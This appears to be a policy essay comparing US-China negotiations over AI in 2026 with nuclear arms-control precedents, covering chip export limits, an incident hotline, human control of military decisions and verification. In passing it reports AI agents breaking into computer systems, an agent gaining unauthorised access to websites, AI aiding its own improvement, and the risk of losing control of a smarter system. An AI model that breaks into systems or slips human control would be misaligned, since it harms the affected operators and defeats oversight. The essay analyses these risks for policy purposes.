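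A few days later, at a forum in Hong Kong, prominent Chinese experts rejected slowing down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development mattered most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. But the experts did not dismiss the danger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that AI had already begun to help improve itself. The speakers disagreed with Amodei and Altman mainly about speed, and they generally favoured working with the United States on safety.

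Trump does not sound frightened. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that "we have to be careful". AI agents have broken into computer systems, but there has been no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, so he has little reason to change his mind. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Liao expects mistakes that cost lives to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

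So the larger fear depends on a forecast, as Bohr's did in 1944, and an official who doubts the forecast can ignore it.

Fear can also lead officials to compete rather than cooperate. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks, was for American laboratories to stay ahead (UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, relaying Reuters). In the Baruch Plan notation, he thinks more dangerous AI raises C, the loss from being cheated, at least as much as R, the loss from a race. A frightening incident gives a government that thinks this way no more reason to sign a treaty.

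Both governments have reason to fear that one of them could mistake an accident for an attack. This fear is much closer to that of October 1962 than to that of 1946, and it gives them a reason to talk to each other but not to stop building AI.

### The American lead in chips

The United States has no monopoly on advanced AI models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the country still had an advantage but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He thinks this makes cooperation harder, and that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

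In chips, by contrast, Bessent thinks China's industry is "probably many years behind". The best processor that Chinese companies can buy under an American licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says these companies have ordered few of them because they want to build their own. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

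The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips (The Straits Times, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). If the United States cut off both sources completely and nothing replaced them, China would have about 60 per cent of the forecast amount.

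That loss may not delay Chinese models by much. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer with 60 per cent of the planned compute would reach a given ability about five and a half months late (log(1/0.6) ÷ log 3 = 0.46 years). The delay could be longer, because developers also need chips to discover better methods and serve customers. It could be shorter if Chinese factories made up some of the loss.

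There are already signs of both effects. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* says the restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. It also reports that Alibaba is training its next main model on chips it designed itself, and that DeepSeek is said to be using Huawei's.

The nuclear record suggests that a supplier starts to offer access when it expects the recipient to get the technology anyway. In the worked example about reactors, sharing became the better choice once the recipient had more than a one-in-five chance of finding another source. American officials seem to think that withholding the best chips still works. They may be right, but the officials who kept uranium from the Soviet Union assumed that the country had little of it, and they were wrong about when it would have a bomb. Bessent's estimate of "many years"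 is somewhat doubtful for the same reason.

The American position in AI therefore looks like its nuclear position in 1953, with a rival close behind and a lead in the supply of equipment, but American policy looks more like that of 1946. The comparison with 1946 is inexact because Congress allowed almost no nuclear exports then, while the United States now sells China some chips. Trump has also suggested that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Eisenhower also offered technology that the United States could spare, but his officials asked for safeguards in return, whereas nobody appears to have offered China chips in exchange for safety rules.

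### Who is asking for restraint

Foreign leaders, company executives and some American legislators are putting pressure on the American government. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded to Wang's essay by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, but reports of the losses do not attribute them to AI. Trump's public position did not change much.

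The executives have more power than the atomic scientists had, because they run the laboratories and could slow down by themselves, but each has a commercial reason not to do so alone. Gong Ke, another speaker in Hong Kong, said that the pace of AI should depend on scientific evidence and market conditions, not on appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. His suspicion is fair when applied to the leading companies, which could gain from rules that held everyone else back, but it does not show that their warnings are false.

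Protests against nuclear tests worked best when people had a specific complaint and governments had a specific remedy available. In 2026 the demands are far from what is under negotiation. Ansari wants a ban, which neither government is discussing. Bessent wants to compare testing methods, and few voters are likely to march for that. The two governments have announced talks, but public pressure can push governments into talks much more easily than into agreements.

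Xi faces no contested election, but The Straits Times reports that the leadership congress due in 2027 adds to his incentive to keep relations with Washington stable. Foreign opinion may influence him more, as it did Soviet leaders in the 1950s, because China gains if the United States looks like the country that refuses rules.

### What each side could trade

Unlike most countries bargaining over AI, the United States and China each have something the other wants. China controls much of the supply of minerals such as gallium and germanium, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. On 24 November it extended its suspension of limits on selling them to the United States, even though its Commerce Ministry had said that the new American chip rules broke the two presidents' understandings and China had threatened countermeasures the week before.

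That was a bargain about trade rather than AI. China gets lower tariffs and, it hopes, fewer new restrictions in return for minerals and aircraft orders. The deal does not require either side to test an AI model or report an accident. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant who thinks easy deals on farm goods could build trust for harder subjects. Eisenhower had a similar hope for cooperation on peaceful atomic energy, but it did not lead to disarmament.

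The same officials also handle both AI and trade. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the September talks on AI, and UDN reports that officials prepared the next round through the channels used for trade talks. This has given AI the attention of powerful officials, but it has also tied the safety talks to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027. A dispute over tariffs could end both the truce and the talks.

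American and Chinese officers have already had this problem with their talks on avoiding accidents at sea, which are held under a 1998 agreement. China suspended the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the officers were meeting again in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit. If a quarrel could interrupt such long-established talks for twenty months, a channel that is only a few months old is at least as fragile.

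### Whether either government would admit inspectors

There is very little sign that either the United States or China would accept outside inspection. Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" seems to rule out an international inspectorate while he is president, and Xi has called for coordination without offering access to Chinese laboratories. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on military decisions. The two governments would also have to agree on which actions count as "major" and how much a person must do before a decision counts as human.

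A commitment to keep people involved in military decisions would be hard to monitor even if both sides wanted to. An inspector would need to see the software that a commander uses in a crisis, and a programmer could change it the next day. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds would still technically be involved. Liao says that the Chinese armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their opponents, and a general on either side who expects the other to save time by leaving people out will be tempted to do the same.

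Both presidents have a reason to keep the rule even without inspection, because neither wants to lose control of his own forces to a machine. The understanding therefore has some value, especially for decisions that could start a nuclear war. It gives much less protection in a drone battle, where a few seconds may decide who wins.

The incident channel needs no inspectors, but governments can report only the incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

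Governments are likely to send alerts only about serious incidents, because an alert can reveal secrets. Suppose an alert reveals secrets worth 5 units to the government that sends it, and prevents a retaliation that would do it 100 units of damage. The government should send the alert if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 5 per cent. If retaliation would do only 20 units of damage, the chance has to be above 25 per cent. Both thresholds double if the other side believes only half of the alerts it receives. A channel like this could therefore work for an attack on a power grid while governments kept quiet about smaller failures, including some that might have warned the other side of a common problem.

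### The nearest nuclear precedents

| Step in 2026 | Nearest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | The hotline of 1963 | No public rules on who runs it or when to use it |
| Comparing tests of advanced models | The American description of coded locks in 1962 | Each side may learn what the other's models can do |
| Human involvement in military decisions | The Soviet proposal of 1954 to renounce the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments reportedly accept it |
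| The Call for Control | The declaration of November 1945 for international control | The governments of 1945 had built the bomb; these have few of the leading AI developers |
| Limits on chip sales | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Some sales continue under licence |

The American and Chinese steps are closest to a hotline. They don't require anyone to give up a model or a chip, and a government would lose little by joining even if its rival ignored the channel. McGuire sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence, and Melanie Sisson, who proposed limits on AI-enabled cyberattacks, told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for more. That is possible, but the American and Soviet governments moved faster in 1963, when they signed a memorandum specifying the hotline's equipment and had the line working about ten weeks later. Ten weeks after the announcement of September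 2026, nobody had publicly explained how to use the American-Chinese channel.

They have not created anything like the International Atomic Energy Agency. No organisation would hold or distribute AI technology, and the United States has been making access harder. The Call for Control comes nearer, because its signatories want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The signatories could start an agency by themselves, as Eisenhower was ready to do without the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower had reactors to offer. An agency started by these 20 countries would have some money and good scientists, and perhaps some influence through the Dutch companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment, but it could not test most of the leading models unless American or Chinese companies let it.

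A control treaty is even further away. Neither government has proposed a limit on training, so inspectors would have nothing to check. The understanding about military decisions is the only step that would restrict what either side may do. Neither side can verify it, so it resembles the promises that Molotov wanted and Dulles distrusted.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some critics think the comparison with nuclear technology is misleading, partly because private companies build AI. In 1946 the American government owned the fissile material and nearly all the plants, so Truman could have handed them to an international authority if Congress had agreed. Trump would have to regulate or buy out companies that own their models and have their own interests in foreign sales, so a negotiator who promises restraint may not be able to deliver it. He recently lobbied Nvidia to reinstate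 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, one of the strongest American supporters of selling advanced chips to China.

Private ownership is an obstacle, but governments have overcome it before. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors into civilian factories, and the chemical industry helped write the protections for its trade secrets. The American government also controls where Nvidia may sell chips, as the November rules show. Companies would probably resist inspection of their models more than of their chips, since the models contain most of what they have to sell.

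A more serious problem is that software is hard to control. No nuclear treaty had to deal with a weapon that people could copy for almost nothing. Defenders of the comparison reply that governments can monitor compute instead, but that works only for models that have not been trained yet.

AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology. A country could give up enrichment and still buy reactor fuel, so most members gave up little by joining the NPT. A limit on AI could affect medicine, banking and almost every office. Compliance would also be hard to inspect without exposing military secrets, because armed forces use the same models and chips as everyone else. In the study of 24 armaments, countries reached almost no agreements on technologies that had many uses and no clear line between civilian and military versions.

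One reply is to restrict only the most dangerous systems. Gao suggests targeting those that might change their own goals, and it is useful that a Chinese adviser has proposed this. But nobody has a reliable test for such systems, so governments would have to use a cruder measure, such as the amount of compute. Gong prefers a comparison with civil aviation, where safety standards and compulsory accident reports have not prevented a large private industry. Aviation is a good model for reporting incidents, but it is less encouraging about military competition, because the proposals for international control of aircraft that began in 1920 were never adopted.

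The hardest objection concerns what each side gains from getting further ahead. Beyond a certain number, additional nuclear weapons added little. If defences stop nine bombs in ten, an attacker with 50 bombs has a 99.5 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and doubling the number adds only about half a percentage point. Once both superpowers had enough, they could accept limits without losing much.

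AI may have no such plateau. Suppose two countries have AI capabilities of 100 and 90, and both improve by 50 per cent a year. The leader stays 11 per cent ahead. But if the leader's better systems speed up its research, so that it improves by 60 per cent a year while its rival still improves by 50 per cent, it is 44 per cent ahead after four years. The rival would then have good reason to reject any agreement that froze the gap, and the leader would have good reason not to stop. Xue's remark that self-improvement has begun suggests that this could happen, although nobody knows how strong the effect is.

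Defenders can answer that the nuclear plateau was not obvious at the time either. The United States kept enlarging its stockpile throughout the 1950s because officials thought the extra bombs mattered. A country with nuclear missiles may also still be able to deter an attack however far its rival's AI advances, unless AI can find and disable the missiles. And if Wang is right that a much smarter system would be hard to control, a lead eventually stops being an advantage, because the country that builds such a system first may lose control of it first. Governments that believed this would have a strong common interest in stopping. Bessent's argument for staying ahead shows that the American government does not believe it yet.
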